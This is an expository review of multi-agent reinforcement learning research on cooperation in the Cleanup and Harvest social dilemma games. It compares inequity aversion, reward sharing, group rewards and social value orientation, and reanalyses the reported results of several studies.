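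The simplified argument matches the experiments only loosely. Two of the five agents in the successful Cleanup groups did most of the cleaning, but two cooperators in a group of five are above the tipping point only if the effective β exceeds 2.5. The actual β was 0.05, and traces raise its effective size only to 1 when γλ is 0.95. The argument also keeps c and d fixed, whereas an agent in the orchard earns almost nothing if nobody cleans and a good deal if two others do.

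Hughes and colleagues also assume, without deriving it, that the fines fall mainly on defectors, but the agent furthest ahead may be a careful harvester in a rich area. The condition also favours cooperation when x is zero, but in this simplified setting nobody is behind at that point, so nobody has a reason to fine. If each cooperator divided a fixed number of fines among the defectors, a defector would be safest when cooperators were rare. The NeurIPS reviewer who had worried about cherry-picking was also unsure why payoffs should change linearly with the number of cooperators. The argument is more useful for showing how the two preferences differ than for predicting how many agents will cooperate.

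### Exploitation, hindsight and the mix of agents

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit agents averse to being ahead. In Cleanup, a selfish agent can stay in the orchard and eat the apples that grow because others clean, with no penalty for being ahead. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked what purpose the method served, given this problem. Designers who control every agent could simply reward all of them for the group's total. If they control only some, aversion to being ahead leaves those agents open to exploitation. The reviewer added that a study of how such preferences evolve should report what each type of agent earns in mixed groups, since evolution would favor the types that earn more.

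The early version of the paper left open whether inequity aversion could evolve among learning agents. Wang and colleagues soon studied a broader version of this question. They kept a population of 50 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or Harvest. A small neural network turned the players' reward traces into an intrinsic reward, and its weights evolved while the agents learned their policies. The researchers did not specify in advance whether being ahead of the others should raise or lower an agent's intrinsic reward.

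When each agent had its own reward network and played with random partners, selection favored agents with high individual returns. These agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a social reward, and only moderately better in Harvest. The researchers report that the networks tended to evolve selfishly, which fits the reviewer's concern about exploitation. Cooperation did evolve when the researchers matched cooperative agents with one another. It also evolved with random partners when all five players shared one reward network and selection depended on the group's total return. These groups performed as well as agents with the hand-designed penalties. Such a social preference can therefore survive selection, but it needs either group-level selection or some protection from selfish agents.

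Hughes and colleagues name another limit of their agents, which judge one another by past outcomes. An agent standing in a full patch is about to get ahead, but the others have no reason to react until it eats. Wang and colleagues tried giving the reward network each agent's estimate of its own future reward instead of its trace of past rewards. With a shared network, this still worked better than having no social reward, but it was less stable than the version with traces and generally performed worse. Wang and colleagues think this is because agents must learn to make good estimates before the estimates are useful, whereas past rewards are informative from the start.

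The mix of preferences also has to be tuned. Even if α and β are fixed and each agent has at most one of the two aversions, a group of five has 21 possible mixes. Combining the aversions could help, since punishment could start cooperation and aversion to being ahead could then sustain it, but the best proportions may differ between games. The rewards that evolved in Wang and colleagues' experiments also differed between games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the evolved networks combined two terms with opposite signs, and the researchers suggest that agents there may have needed a more complex reward to keep one another from over-harvesting.

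## Where inequity aversion fails, and the proposed repairs

The agents in the 2018 experiments played in groups of five, had identical abilities and could observe everyone's recent rewards. Later researchers changed these conditions. Inequity aversion still usually worked better than selfish learning in Cleanup, but results conflict for Harvest, where in the worst case the agents lost thousands of points by fining one another.

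### Fines that get out of hand

In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues tested the 2018 reward on PPO agents, with every agent's true rewards as input. They chose the reward's weights for each game using three training runs, then trained eight new groups from scratch. In Cleanup, groups of five inequity-averse agents earned 964 points on average, compared with 248 for plain PPO. In Harvest, groups of seven plain PPO agents stripped the map early and earned 211. The inequity-averse groups averaged −1,935, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±4,576.

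Apples can only add points, so these agents must have lost theirs through the fining beam. The width of the interval suggests that one group accounts for almost all of the loss. With eight runs, the interval extends about 2.365 standard errors either side of the mean, so the standard error was about 1,935, the same size as the mean. Seven groups scoring zero and one scoring −15,480 would produce these figures. If two groups had shared the loss equally, the other six would have needed more than 1,000 points each to produce the same figures, and no type of agent in the study averaged that much in Harvest.

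A score of −15,480 corresponds to about 300 hits per episode, or roughly one every three steps. The other groups seem to have failed with less firing. Mohamed and colleagues write that the inequity-averse agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, which fits this split. An agent that gets ahead risks being fined, so eating very little may be the safest policy.

Such fights can happen without envy. In the same study, agents whose reward rose with their estimates of how well the others were doing averaged −1,604 in Harvest, with an interval of ±4,721. By similar arithmetic, this result is consistent with seven groups scoring near 390 and one near −15,600. Rare fights are also easy to miss when choosing settings. If one run in eight ends in a fight, there is about a two-in-three chance that three tuning runs will include none.

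### Whether the Harvest result holds up

The two experiments differ in many ways, so these numbers don't refute the 2018 result. Hughes and colleagues trained five A3C agents that each saw a 15-by-15 window. Mohamed and colleagues trained seven PPO agents for 5 million steps, or about 5,000 episodes, and each agent saw the whole map.

Two other differences may matter more. First, the 2018 agents could observe every player's reward trace. In the 2026 version the traces affect an agent's reward, but its policy sees only the map, where all the other agents have the same colour. An agent can therefore lose reward for being behind but cannot tell who is ahead, which makes it hard to aim fines at the agents that over-harvest. Second, Mohamed and colleagues gave all seven agents the same preference, so an agent that lost 50 points had a strong reason to retaliate, whereas in 2018 a single enforcer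 among four ordinary agents had been enough to curb over-harvesting.

Other tests gave mixed results. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten DQN agents in a version of Harvest with the time-out beam. An appendix reports that inequity-averse agents, with an α of 3 and a β of 0.05, outperformed selfish ones over ten trials. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Yu Wei and colleagues at the University of Tokyo found the opposite with two agents and the fining beam, but they ran each method only once in Harvest.

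| Study | Agents | Algorithm | Beam | Inequity-averse compared with selfish agents in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | A3C | Fine | Better |
| Demir and colleagues | 10 | DQN | Time-out | Better |
| Wei and colleagues | 2 | A2C | Fine | 0.43 per step against 0.49 (one run) |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Fine | −1,935 per episode against 211 |

*Role Play* (Long, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also provides some indirect evidence. It paired seven kinds of agents with pre-trained partners in a two-player Harvest. All seven pairings earned less with an inequity-averse partner than with a selfish one, and one scored about −27. The inequity-averse partner used the 2018 weights but compared rewards step by step, without the traces meant to solve the problem this causes, so the result is only weak evidence about the full method.

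The 2018 finding for Harvest is best treated as unconfirmed. The later success used time-outs, which can protect apples without teaching agents restraint. None of the later tests placed a lone enforcer among ordinary agents, the setup that gave the most striking part of the original result.

### Estimating what others earn

Inequity aversion also requires every agent's rewards, which an agent outside a simulation usually can't see. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent estimate them from its own experience, a method they call self-reference. During training, each agent receives the others' observations and actions but not their rewards. It then takes these steps:

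1. It trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It keeps up to 2,048 past examples with a nonzero reward, so that an agent that spends its time cleaning doesn't forget what an apple is worth.
2. It applies the model to another agent's observations and action. The result is an estimate of what it would have earned in that agent's place.
3. It adds up these estimates in a reward trace for each agent.
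4. It adds a look-ahead to each trace and uses the results in the inequity aversion formula.

The penalties stay off for the first 20,000 steps while the model learns. The estimates can match the true rewards only if every agent earns the same reward for the same event, as they do in the standard games.

The look-ahead corrects a weakness of traces, which count only what an agent has already received. An agent that has just been cleaning looks poor, even if the orchard is about to fill with apples that it can eat. An agent averse to being ahead then responds to a gap that would soon have closed. To prevent this, agent i gives agent j the score

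xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + wγVᵢ(oⱼ′), where w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ).

Here eᵢⱼ is the estimated trace, oⱼ′ is what j observes next, and Vᵢ is the return i predicts it would get in that position. The factor w puts the two parts on the same scale, because an agent that earns r at every step has a trace of r/(1 − γλ) and an expected return of r/(1 − γ).

For example, w is 0.2 if γ is 0.99 and γλ is 0.95. Suppose an eater has a trace of 10 but has just emptied the orchard, so its predicted return is 20. A cleaner has a trace of 0 but is about to reach newly grown apples, so its predicted return is 60. The eater's score is about 14.0 and the cleaner's is about 11.9, so the look-ahead shrinks the gap from 10 to about 2.

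With this method, inequity-averse groups earned 1,353 points in Cleanup. The worst-off agent earned 252, compared with 96 when agents used true rewards. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The look-ahead seems to explain the improvement, since it doubled the self-referenced agents' return. Without it, they would have earned less than the 964 points earned by agents that used true rewards and no look-ahead.

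Mohamed and colleagues suspect that true rewards were the obstacle because they make a cleaner look so far behind. Agents with true rewards stopped eating when given a strong aversion to being ahead, so the tuning procedure chose a weak one.

### Where the estimates enter

In the method just described, the estimates change an agent's reward. Mohamed and colleagues also tried leaving the reward alone and using the estimates to weight the policy update. The agent calculates how much better things went for another agent than its own predictions suggested, and makes its own recent action more or less likely accordingly. They combined both methods with inequity aversion, with a benevolent preference that values the others' average outcome, and with social value orientation, which sets a ratio between one's own outcome and that of others. The average results over eight runs were:

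| Agents | Cleanup, group | Cleanup, worst-off | Harvest, group | Harvest, worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead in reward | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in update | 590 | 40 | 212 | 27 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
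| Benevolence, estimates in reward | 1,512 | 0 | −1,604 | −522 |
| Benevolence, estimates in update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| Social value orientation, estimates in reward | 1,357 | 0 | 280 | 4 |
| Social value orientation, estimates in update | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |

Inequity aversion works poorly in the policy update because it no longer penalizes the agent for being ahead. Being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own results to those of others. Benevolence suits the update better. In Harvest, an agent that strips a patch lowers its estimate of how well placed the others are, which makes it less likely to do so again. The benevolent agents ate their apples at step 195 on average, compared with step 46 for plain PPO.

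Self-referenced inequity aversion achieved little in Harvest. Tuning gave it a weaker aversion to being behind, so the agents had less reason to fire, but their 271 points were no better than the score of a control that ignored the other agents and only rescaled each agent's own reward. The control earned 302, with 31 for the worst-off agent. A modest gain over plain PPO in this version of Harvest is therefore not good evidence that a social preference helped.

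Another shortcoming is that traces restart in every episode, so they don't show when the same agent always does the unpleasant work. Mohamed and colleagues studied this in Escape Room, where at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, before the others can leave and earn 10. Self-referenced inequity-averse agents reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three pulled the lever every time. The researchers then added a record of every agent's estimated returns over past episodes and used it to make gains worth less to agents that had been ahead. The agents now shared the lever-pulling, and the worst-off earned 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1.

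However, the group's total fell to 13.1 because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was. If each pulls the lever with probability 0.35, exactly three do so with probability 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18, which matched the observed frequency. The ledger also didn't improve results in Cleanup, where the work is continuous and agents can't simply take turns from one episode to the next.

### When agents see only part of the map

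The look-ahead depends on a full view of the map. Mohamed and colleagues repeated the experiments with a 15-by-15 window, the size the 2018 agents had. Self-referenced inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead then earned nothing in Cleanup, though they earned about 400 with a network that had memory. In Harvest, they did no better than plain PPO.

The reward estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards, so they did not cause the failure. Without the look-ahead, the same agents earned 111 in Cleanup, which is low but above zero. Agents given the true rewards earned 573 without the look-ahead and nothing with it. An agent has to judge another's prospects from a window that may show a view of the map it has never had. If it misjudges them, it reacts to an inequality that doesn't exist.

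Under the conditions closest to the original experiment, this repair made inequity aversion perform worse, and agents still benefited from access to the true rewards. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update did much better, earning about 1,280 in Cleanup and 646 in Harvest. An error in the update makes learning noisier but, unlike an error in the reward, doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve.

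### Larger groups

Inequity aversion with true rewards also did worse as groups grew, even though Mohamed and colleagues tuned it separately for each size. In Cleanup, groups of three, five and seven earned 820, 964 and 345 points, or about 273, 193 and 49 per agent. With estimates and the look-ahead, the same groups earned 664, 1,353 and 1,006. In Harvest, groups of nine averaged −12,818 with true rewards and −5,735 with estimates, and benevolent agents also ended below zero at that size.

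Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a larger group gives each agent more others to fall behind, though they didn't isolate the cause. This can't be the whole explanation, because the formula averages the gaps by dividing the penalties by N − 1. That division may be part of the problem in Cleanup. With a β of 0.05 and a γλ of 0.95, an agent that is ahead of everyone avoids 1/(N − 1) in later penalties for each apple that another agent eats. This saving is 0.5 in a group of three, 0.25 in a group of five and about 0.17 in a group of seven. What an agent gives up to clean doesn't fall in the same way, so a larger group needs a stronger aversion to get the same effort from each agent.

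Adding agents creates a different problem in Harvest, because more of them can start or join a fight. Counting each direction separately, there are 20 ways for one agent to fine another in a group of five, 42 in a group of seven, and 72 in a group of nine.

### Agents with different rewards

Equal rewards can be a bad target if some agents earn more for the same behaviour. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The table gives the sentence of the first offender, followed by that of the repeat offender:

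| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| First offender cooperates | 1 year, 6 years | 3 years, 5 years |
| First offender defects | 0 years, 8 years | 2 years, 7 years |

In a prisoner's dilemma between a first offender and a repeat offender, each serves a year less by defecting, whatever the other does. But the repeat offender always serves longer than the first offender, so comparing their sentences doesn't show who cooperated.

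Adding inequity aversion makes the repeat offender more likely to defect. Their prison sentences differ by five years if both players cooperate, but by only two if the repeat offender alone defects. Defecting saves the repeat offender a year and also takes 3α off its penalty for being behind. The first offender always has the shorter sentence, and prefers to cooperate whenever β is above 1/3, even if the repeat offender defects. With such a β, the two settle on the outcome in which the first offender cooperates and the repeat offender defects.

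Demir and colleagues rescale each prisoner's outcomes from 0 for its own worst to 1 for its own best. Mutual cooperation is worth 0.67 to both, and mutual defection 0.33. A lone defector gets 1 and the other prisoner gets 0. Only the inequity penalties use these values, and the prisoners still serve their original sentences. There is now no inequality when both cooperate, while a prisoner that defects alone saves one year but creates a gap of 1. If β is above 1, the penalty for that gap outweighs the year saved, so neither prisoner has a reason to abandon mutual cooperation.

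In a grid game, the researchers rescale the reward traces:

ēᵢ(t) = (eᵢ(t) − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ)/(eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ),

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values of agent i's trace so far in the episode. This is only a rough substitute for what an agent could have earned. Demir and colleagues set λ to 0.9 and γ to 0.99, so a trace keeps 89 per cent of its value from one step to the next. An agent that eats an apple at every step and one that eats at every second step would both settle at scores of 0.89 or more, although the first takes twice as much. The rescaling removes unfair comparisons between agents with different rewards, but it can also hide real over-harvesting.

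Their second change multiplies each agent's α and β by a personal weight, so that agents with more influence have stronger social preferences. In Harvest, the weight was 6 for agents that earned more per apple and 4 for those that earned less. The researchers compare this to progressive taxation. But the weight applies to both penalties, so a privileged agent also becomes more averse to earning less than others, which isn't obviously a form of social responsibility. The designer also has to choose the weights by hand for each game.

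The third change lets agents work without seeing everyone's trace at every step. Each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's rescaled trace and records when it last updated that estimate. If the other agent is in view, it reads the current value directly. If not, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see, so information spreads from agent to agent. Agents still have to disclose their rescaled traces to those around them, so this change doesn't solve the problem of private rewards that Mohamed and colleagues address.

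Demir and colleagues tested the changes in two unequal versions of Harvest. In one, five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. The high earners had a good sustainability score mainly because half the group had stopped harvesting. With the changes, both types of agent harvested, fired less often, and had similar sustainability scores.

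In the other version, all agents earned the same, but five had a wider time-out beam. Ordinary inequity aversion improved returns and sustainability compared with selfish learning, but widened the gap between the two types of agent. The revised method closed the gap and reduced the fighting. It combined all three changes in both versions, so we can't tell from these results how much each change contributed.

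Mohamed and colleagues ran a related test in Cleanup, where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. A self-referenced agent misses this difference because it values the others' apples as it would its own. That did little harm, since even agents given the true rewards didn't divide the apples by value. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and ended with roughly twice the return. This outcome is fair under rescaling but unequal under the original formula, so designers have to decide which standard they want before they can say whether the agents succeeded.

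### Rewarding what happens next

The method that Wei and colleagues posted in July 2026 uses future rewards instead of past ones. It also combines a preference for equality with altruism, so an agent benefits when others do well, even if the gap between them stays the same. For two agents with non-negative returns, its utility is

u = (αRₛᵉˡᶠ^ρ + (1 − α)Rₒₜₕₑᵣ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where each R is a discounted return from the current step onwards. Here α is the weight on an agent's own return, not its aversion to being behind, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. Suppose α is 0.3, the agent's return is 10 and its partner's is 2. The utility is 4.4 when ρ is 1, but only about 3.4 when ρ is 0.2. If both returns are 6, it is 6 in either case.

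(The paper describes a ρ of 0 as indifference to inequality. In fact the formula is a simple weighted sum when ρ is 1, and approaches a weighted geometric mean, which does favour equality, as ρ approaches 0.)

The agents don't need to predict these returns before they act. After an episode, the algorithm computes the utility from what both agents earned following each action and uses it in place of the agent's own return. If an agent cleans the river and its partner then eats more apples, the cleaning gets credit for those apples. This avoids the problem of the cleaner looking poor, but it still requires access to everyone's rewards.

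Wei and colleagues first tested pairs of agents in Cleanup, with a cleaning beam that failed half the time. Over ten trials, their method earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.12 for selfish agents. Agents that learned from the pair's average reward earned 0.18. Both agents used the beam at least 50 times per episode, the threshold for counting as a cleaner, in nine trials with the new method but only two with inequity aversion. The difference was smaller when the beam always worked: both agents were cleaners in six trials with the new method and three with inequity aversion.

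In Harvest, the new method earned 0.72 points per step in its single run, against 0.58 for agents that learned from the average reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones. One run isn't enough to rank the methods, particularly the last two. But inequity aversion might not help in Harvest because the two selfish agents had an equality score of 0.99 out of 1 even while stripping the map, which left almost no inequality for an averse agent to correct.

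The researchers also varied the two preferences separately. In Cleanup, a stronger preference for equality made the agents share the apples and the work more evenly, but didn't increase the total amount of cleaning. Stronger altruism increased it, although returns and work became very unequal when agents gave almost no weight to their own rewards. In Harvest, five agents did about equally well at every ρ between 1 and −1, and even a ρ of −10 helped them only partly. With two agents, however, enough altruism prevented the usual decline in returns during training.

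## Rewards that count other agents' gains

An agent with inequity aversion responds to gaps between its own reward and those of others. A more direct approach is to raise an agent's reward whenever another agent earns something. In the extreme version, every agent learns from the group's total reward. In partial versions, an apple eaten by another agent adds a fraction of what the agent would get for eating it itself. These rewards have produced some of the highest group totals in Harvest and Cleanup, but in many of the successful groups a few agents eat most of the apples.

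### Group reward and lazy agents

A group reward (also called a common or team reward) gives every agent the total or average of what all of them earn. All the agents then have the same aim, so none can gain at the group's expense. Under the 2018 regrowth rule, for example, the last apple in a patch is worth 1.98 to a group of five if they leave it and 1 if one of them eats it. An agent that earns the group's total therefore does better by leaving the apple, no matter who collects the new ones, and gains nothing by reaching an apple before another agent does.

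The drawback is that each agent's reward becomes a noisier measure of what its own actions achieved. If each of an agent's six partners eats an apple with probability 0.1 at every step, they eat 12 apples on average over 20 steps, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. One extra apple from the agent's own choice is less than a third of that standard deviation. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found that agents with a single joint reward receive spurious rewards, which come from their teammates' actions. They also identified a "lazy agent" problem, which they attributed to agents seeing only part of the game.

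A lazy agent stops contributing once another agent has learned something useful. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the lazy agent's exploration could disrupt the other agent's work and lower their shared reward, so it learns to stay inactive. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) adds that agents can become complacent because they can't work out their own contribution to the joint reward. Free-riding has a different cause, since a free-rider in Cleanup earns more by leaving the work to others. A lazy agent with a group reward would earn more if it found something useful to do, but it fails to learn this.

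Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to learn the team's expected return as a sum of separate values, one for each agent. When Guo and colleagues tested this method in *SocialJax*, it outperformed individual rewards in all three versions of Harvest. In Cleanup, however, its agents cleaned only about 14 river tiles, compared with 110 for agents with a plain group reward. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the simple sum, which can't represent complex interactions between agents. Cleanup has such an interaction, since one agent's cleaning achieves little unless at least two others clean too.

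Hughes and colleagues gave several reasons for not treating group reward as a solution, or even as a relevant baseline for their own work:

- It assumes the altruism whose emergence they wanted to study.
- Spurious rewards become a bigger problem as the group grows.
- Outside a simulation, the group's total may be unavailable, for example for reasons of privacy.
- The agents overfit to their partners' outcomes, so the method may not extend to large groups whose tasks mix cooperation and competition.

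The objection about altruism concerns the purpose of their research, not how well group reward works. The objection about privacy applies equally to inequity aversion. The objection about spurious rewards is the one that experiments in Harvest and Cleanup can test most directly, and later results support it mainly in Cleanup.

### Exchanging part of the reward

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, proposed a middle course called reward exchange. Before the game starts, n agents agree that each will keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

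rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ rⱼ,

where the sum runs over everyone except i. If s is 1, each agent keeps everything it earns. If s is 1/n, every agent receives the group's average, which amounts to a group reward.

The first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. If each player keeps 60 per cent of its reward and gives the rest to the other, cooperating with a cooperator still yields 3, but defecting yields only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and defecting yields 1. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

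If agents keep 75 per cent of their rewards, cooperating and defecting are worth the same, and if they keep more, defecting is better. Willis and colleagues call this limit the game's self-interest level, the largest share agents can keep while cooperation remains each one's best choice whatever the others do. Agents must therefore give away at least 25 per cent to resolve the dilemma. This minimum measures how far individual incentives diverge from the group's interest, but not how hard cooperation is to learn.

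A similar threshold applies to the last apple. If five agents share the new apples equally, leaving the last one is worth about 0.40 to each agent, with or without an exchange. An agent that eats it keeps only s, so leaving it is better when s is below 0.40. With seven agents, the threshold drops to 0.28 because each agent's share of the future harvest is smaller.

Players who share rewards equally can give away more than necessary. In one three-player game, each player's cooperation helps only the next player in a circle. The players can keep 60 per cent of their rewards if they divide the rest equally, but 75 per cent if each shares only with the player whose cooperation helps it.

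Reward exchange only redistributes the game's rewards, so self-interested agents could agree to it if they can make binding agreements and value the rewards equally. They might have no such reason to adopt an intrinsic reward, although in a simulation the learning algorithm receives the same numbers in either case.

### How much sharing Harvest and Cleanup need

Researchers have to estimate a grid game's self-interest level by training agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, started with one PPO agent and added others until there were seven, with no exchange of rewards. In Harvest, groups of two to four maintained good returns, but groups of five to seven stripped the map. The researchers then lowered s in stages to see when these selfish agents would start to cooperate.

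In Harvest, the group's return averaged 295 when agents kept 33 per cent of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29 per cent. The estimated self-interest level lies between those two shares in Harvest, and between 25 and 29 per cent in Cleanup. At the lower ends of these ranges, another agent's apple is worth 0.4 times as much to an agent as its own in Harvest, and 0.5 times as much in Cleanup. Neither game required a full group reward, under which each of seven agents keeps 14 per cent.

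These estimates rest on five training runs per setting. The Cleanup estimate also depends on the statistical cutoff. The researchers rejected the 29 per cent setting at a p-value of 0.06, but it would have passed under the more common cutoff of 0.05. The method measures how much sharing is needed to get a group that is already selfish to cooperate. Agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more than the estimated share, although they took longer.

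Guo and colleagues tested reward exchange in *SocialJax*, also with seven agents. They describe each setting by the value of another agent's reward relative to one's own:

| Average return | Individual reward | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share each agent keeps | 100% | 40% | 25% | 18% | 14% |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
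| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

In Harvest, more sharing always helped, and a group reward gave the best results on every map. A sharing ratio of 0.25 achieved almost nothing on the open map but nearly tripled the return where rooms had a single entrance. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder without walls to divide the apples. They conclude that the open map requires a common reward, because only a common reward came within 5 per cent of the best result there. But the ratio of 0.75 missed this cutoff by 6 points, which is less than either standard deviation (21 and 35).

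In Cleanup, agents with a group reward did far better than selfish agents but earned little more than half as much as agents that gave others' rewards half the weight of their own. This fits Hughes and colleagues' worry about spurious rewards and Guo and colleagues' suggestion that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier, but the results don't isolate that cause. The agents that gave others' rewards half weight cleaned 107 tiles and those with the group reward cleaned 110, so the first group's extra apples can't have come from more cleaning. Those agents may have timed their cleaning better or wasted fewer apples.

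Willis and colleagues found weak evidence of the same drawback in a third game, about mushrooms, in which the incentives turned out not to conflict. Exchanging rewards slightly lowered the group's return in that game, probably because there was no dilemma to resolve and the exchange only made it harder for agents to learn what was good for them.

### Social value orientation

Social psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an intrinsic reward by describing any distribution of rewards as an angle:

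θ = arctan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ),

where rᵢ is agent i's reward and r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the others, both smoothed over time as in the 2018 method. The angle is 0° if only agent i earns anything, 45° if it earns as much as the average of the others, and 90° if only the others earn. Each agent has a target angle, θˢⱽᴼ, and learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θˢⱽᴼ − θ|,

where rᵢ is now its reward at the current step and w sets the strength of the preference.

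In the earlier group of five agents, with reward traces of 10, 4, 4, 1 and 1, the leader has 10 and the other four average 2.5. The leader's angle is therefore arctan(2.5/10), or about 14°. With a w of 0.1 and angles in radians, the leader loses 0.024 at this step if its target is 0°, 0.054 if it is 45°, and 0.133 if it is 90°.

The usual labels for these targets are selfish, prosocial and altruistic, but they don't quite fit the formula. An agent with a target of 0° isn't indifferent to others, since it loses a little whenever they earn anything. An agent with a target of 90° can avoid the penalty entirely by eating nothing, as long as someone else eats something. Doubling everyone's rewards leaves all the angles unchanged, so this preference concerns proportions more than amounts. (Mohamed and colleagues use the same name for a reward that adds up an agent's own outcome and the others'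 average, with weights set by the angle. In that version, others' gains always count.)

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the patches are too far apart to affect one another. Every agent had the same target in some populations, while in others the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation of between 5.6° and 11.3°.

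| Population | HarvestPatch, return | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, return | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (equality-seeking) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
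| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch, but most of the reward went to a few of them. McKee and colleagues interpret this as a variant of the lazy agent problem. If every agent prefers that others have the apples, someone has to eat them, so a minority specialises in eating while the rest support it. Mixed populations averaging 75° shared their rewards much more evenly in both games, and in Cleanup they also earned more than three times as much as the altruists.

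The researchers examined one successful mixed population in each game to see how the preference changed behavior. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple of a patch and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting across patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and tended to leave the orchard for the river while apples were still in view.

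McKee and colleagues argue that diversity itself helps, but their experiment doesn't separate diversity from the average target. They trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the altruists in both respects. A direct comparison is possible at 45°, where the mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch (with a standard deviation of 236) and the uniform ones earned 666. Both earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Comparing the mixed populations with each other gives better evidence. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned somewhat more when the targets were both high and varied, but the researchers found no such effect in Cleanup.

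*SocialJax* includes the same reward but gives every agent in a group the same target. In Cleanup, groups with targets of 0°, 22.5° and 45° earned 0, 0 and 51, while groups at 67.5° and 90° earned 1,060 and 1,411. So a group can do well in Cleanup without a mix of preferences if its shared target is high enough. On the open Harvest map, altruistic groups left more apples standing than groups with a common reward (about 38 compared with 24) but earned less (255 compared with 420). Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may leave apples for others to pick, and then nobody picks them.

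### Why equality-seeking agents failed in Cleanup

McKee and colleagues liken their 45° populations to inequity-averse agents, but those populations earned 1 point in Cleanup, where inequity aversion had its clearest success in 2018. The 45° groups in *SocialJax* later did badly too, and Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents again did well, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Neither team compared the two rewards directly, but the formulas and the training suggest several reasons for the difference.

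The most important difference is probably how the two rewards treat an agent that cleans. The successful agents of 2018 were averse only to being ahead, so they weren't penalised for falling behind while cleaning. A 45° target penalises an agent for being either ahead or behind. In the example above, an agent in last place with a trace of 1 has an angle of about 78° and loses 0.058, slightly more than the leader. Cleaning while others eat moves an agent towards last place. Hughes and colleagues had already found that aversion to being behind doesn't help in Cleanup.

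The penalty for being ahead is also much weaker. The leader loses 0.054 with a 45° target, compared with 0.375 under inequity aversion with a β of 0.05. Its loss can't exceed about 0.08 per step however far ahead it gets, because its angle can't be more than 45° from the target. McKee and colleagues chose a w of 0.1 for Cleanup because it worked best for altruists, then used it for every population. Guo and colleagues also chose w with altruistic agents. The equality-seeking agents might have done better with a w tuned for them, as Hughes and colleagues had tuned α and β for inequity-averse agents.

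Both preferences also need some inequality to act on. If nobody cleans, no apples grow, and all five agents are equal because they have nothing. Hughes and colleagues reported in 2018 that agents in Cleanup learned to cooperate first, so there were apples to divide and an agent that was ahead to penalise. McKee's selfish populations ended with a return of −10, so they presumably never started growing apples. Valuing others' gains gives an agent a reason to grow the first apples that valuing equality alone does not.

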